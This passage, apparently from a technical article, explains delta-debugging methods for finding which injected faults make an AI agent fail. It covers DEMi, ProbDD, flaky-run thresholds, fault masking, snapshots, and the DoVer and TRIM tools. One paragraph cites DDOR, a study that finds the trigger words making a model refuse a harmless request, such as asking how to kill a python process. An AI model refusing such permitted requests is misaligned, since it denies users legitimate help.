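DEMi separates external events, such as starting a process, restarting it or sending it a client request, from the internal messages that processes send one another. It applies delta debugging to the external events and allows a restart only after a start of the same process. It treats client requests as independent, so it doesn't support requests that depend on earlier ones.

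Internal messages are harder to handle, because removing a client's request also removes every message it would have caused, and later messages may carry different sequence numbers. For each set of external events, DEMi first follows the original order as closely as it can. It delivers messages that match the original ones, skips those that no longer exist and leaves new ones waiting. The tester can write a short function that specifies which fields to ignore when DEMi compares messages. If the bug doesn't appear, DEMi tries nearby orders, in which messages need to match only by type, until the budget for that set runs out. It then tries to remove internal deliveries as well.

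On ten bugs in the data-processing system Spark and an implementation of the Raft agreement protocol, DEMi's reduced schedules were between 1 and 4.6 times the size of the smallest possible one, with a median of 1.6. They were typically a quarter the size of those from the team's earlier tool. To get these reductions, Scott and colleagues had to control the delivery of messages and timers, use the same random numbers in every run, and make Spark sort a table whose order changed from run to run.

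### Choosing what to remove

ddmin splits the set in a fixed order, whatever it has learned. ProbDD, from Wang, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Delta Debugging*, estimates the probability that each element is essential and uses the estimates to choose how many elements to remove, and which.

Suppose the tester guesses that each of the eight faults has a probability of 1/4 of being essential. The agent then still fails with probability 0.75ᵏ when k faults are removed, so a test removes k × 0.75ᵏ faults on average. This is 0.75 for one fault, 1.13 for two and 1.27 for three or four, and it falls after that. The search tries removing faults 1 to 4, and the agent passes, so at least one of the four is essential. By Bayes' rule, the probability for each of them rises to 0.25 / (1 − 0.75⁴) = 0.37. The search next tries removing faults 5 to 8, which each still have a probability of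 0.25. It eventually finds {3, 6} in nine or ten different tests, depending on how it breaks ties, while ddmin takes 16.

On 40 test subjects, replacing ddmin with ProbDD in two reduction tools made their results 59% and 12% smaller and cut their running time by 63% and 45%. *Deep Dive into Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (2024) describes ProbDD's results as state-of-the-art. A fault search could also start from better guesses than 1/4, since it may already have injected some of the eight faults individually.

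### When the same schedule passes and fails

Delta debugging works on a language model when each test is a single reply. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) uses it to find the shortest phrase that makes a model refuse a harmless request. In the paper's example, "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" reduces to "kill". A test of an agent, however, is a whole run, and repeating it can give a different result.

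Each test therefore estimates a failure rate. With 14 runs per schedule, as before, the 16 tests take 224 runs, or 9.7 hours at MCP-Injector's pace. The worst case of 88 tests would take 53 hours.

The tester also needs a rule for turning 14 results into a pass or a fail. When DEMi can't fully control a system, it replays each schedule several times and counts the bug as reproduced if any attempt triggers it. That works for a bug that never appears without its cause, but agents also fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose the agent fails 2% of runs even with no faults. Twelve of the 16 tests should pass, which takes 168 runs, and the chance that at least one of those runs fails is 1 − 0.98¹⁶⁸ = 97%. Under DEMi's rule, the search would almost certainly treat a harmless set of faults as reproducing the failure at some point, and so discard a fault that mattered.

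A threshold works better. If the original schedule breaks the agent in 80% of runs, the tester can run each set seven times and count it as failing if at least three runs fail. A set with an 80% failure rate looks harmless in about one in 200 tests, and a set with a 2% rate looks harmful in about one in 4,000. This halves the number of runs to 112. The rule would work poorly for a schedule that breaks the agent only 30% of the time, since it would miss the failure in 65% of tests. Schedules that fail most often usually take fewer runs to reduce, so it makes sense to start with them.

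The failure rate can also decline gradually as faults are removed, because each unneeded fault might add a little to it by making the transcript longer or using up calls. If the search accepted any removal that lowered the rate by up to ten points from the previous set, six removals could take it from 80% to 20%. The search should therefore compare each set's failure rate with that of the original schedule.

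#### Removing an early fault

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* points out that one mistake early in an agent's run can affect every later step. Removing a fault can do the same. Suppose a schedule has a timeout at call 1, stale data at call 2 and a lost reply at call 3. With the timeout, the agent calls O, then C, then courier P. Without it, the agent calls O, then P, so the stale data affects the booking with P, and the lost reply never happens because there is no third call.

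One remedy, based on DEMi's matching, is to attach each fault to the call or reply it was meant for, such as the first reply from C, instead of to a position in the run. The harness should also record which faults took effect. In the eight-fault example, if fault 3 is absent, an agent that never calls C when O is working runs the same way with or without fault 6. Testing a set with fault 6 therefore also gives the result for the same set without it, and vice versa, which saves some tests.

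#### Faults that mask each other

If adding a fault never repaired a failing run, every subset of a passing set would pass too. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) uses this property, called monotonicity, to skip tests. In the example, tests 3 to 6 and 10 to 13 cover only subsets of the two halves that passed at the start, so half of the 16 tests would be unnecessary.

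However, faults can mask each other, as when an outage at courier Q prevents the double shipment that a lost reply from P would cause. If a run with both faults passes, a search that concludes the lost reply is harmless would miss a fault that breaks the agent on its own. The tester can skip subsets of fault sets that passed to save time, but should then run each fault in the final set alone and, if the budget allows, each fault that the search set aside.

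Masking also hides second causes. A schedule might contain stale data from O as well as these two courier faults. The agent would ship one part to the wrong address, and the search would reduce the schedule to the stale data. Zeller suggests looking for other causes by running delta debugging again on the remaining faults. That would find nothing here, because the agent passes with only the two courier faults.

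#### Starting from a saved prefix

The harness can start each test from a snapshot of one clean run, taken just before the test's first fault. Suppose a task takes 20 calls of equal length, with eight faults, one after every second call from call 2 to call 16. A test whose earliest fault is fault 3, which comes after call 6, needs to run only the last 14 calls.

The 16 tests in the table then take 202 calls instead of 320, so running each test 14 times takes 6.1 hours instead of 9.7. The saving is larger when the faults come late in the run. A snapshot taken after fault 3 would save more, but every test would then share one reaction to that fault, and the agent's reaction is part of what the tests measure. The result also depends on a single clean prefix, so the tester should check the final pair of faults in a few complete runs.

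### Two tools that rerun an agent's work

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests suspected causes of failed runs in multi-agent systems. It splits the log wherever the system made a new plan, and a language model names a suspect step in each part. The tool then rewrites the plan or the instruction at that step, restores the system's saved state and lets it continue. It does each rerun three times and counts the suspicion as confirmed if at least two succeed.

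Reading the log alone is an unreliable way to find the fault that caused a failure. In one set of cases, GPT-4o with an improved prompt picked the same step as human annotators only 24% of the time. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 cases and found the human annotation doubtful in 14, often because one run contained several separate attempts, each with its own mistakes.

| Tasks | Parts edited and rerun | Reruns that succeeded | Suspicions confirmed | Suspicions refuted | Inconclusive |
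|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web tasks from AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| Mixed-difficulty tasks from GAIA | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Easier tasks from GAIA | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

The remaining suspicions were partly confirmed. On maths problems, in a different agent framework, 49% of reruns succeeded. Many tests were inconclusive because an agent couldn't carry out the new instruction. One web agent, for example, had no tool for jumping to the end of a page. After the team added one and improved how the agent read PDF files, three previously inconclusive cases succeeded.

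A successful rerun doesn't prove that the suspect step caused the failure, because the agent might have succeeded on a second try without the edit. An agent that succeeds on 30% of unedited reruns would pass at least two of three 22% of the time. The main comparisons are with two methods that have a model criticise its final answer, and neither rescued any of 26 failed cases. Reruns from the same saved state without the edit would be a better control.

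*TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) removes unnecessary edits from the patches that coding agents produce in successful runs. The paper reports that agents often leave abandoned attempts in their final patches. One agent changed 21 lines to fix a flaw in the Linux kernel when three would have been enough. TRIM works backwards through the run, trying to remove each group of edits made between two test runs. It then tries whole files, and finally single edits. It accepts a removal if the tests still pass and the patch gets shorter.

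Across four coding agents, TRIM shortened patches for kernel bugs by 17.9% to 32.9%. On one agent's patches, it removed 32.9% with about 2,600 validations, while delta debugging removed 31.5% with about 5,200. A version that made one pass at each level, and so didn't guarantee a 1-minimal result, removed 32.0% with about 2,400 validations. TRIM removed 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as the best prompt asking a language model to shorten the patch. Between 3.8% and 44.9% of the model's versions were invalid, for example because the bug came back or the patch grew. These results are a reason to test which faults mattered instead of asking a model to pick them from the log.

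DoVer changes the instructions that agents receive and TRIM deletes edits that an agent made, so neither reduces a set of injected faults. A fault reducer could still copy TRIM's grouping, for instance by first removing all the faults from one stage of the task. Suppose the eight faults fall into four stages, in the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8. Working backwards, the search removes faults 7 and 8, keeps the next two pairs because the agent passes when either is removed, and removes faults 1 and 2. It then tries removing the remaining four faults one at a time. This takes eight tests, and a ninth with fault 3 alone confirms that {3, 6} is 1-minimal. At 14 runs per test, nine tests take about five and a half hours, even without snapshots.
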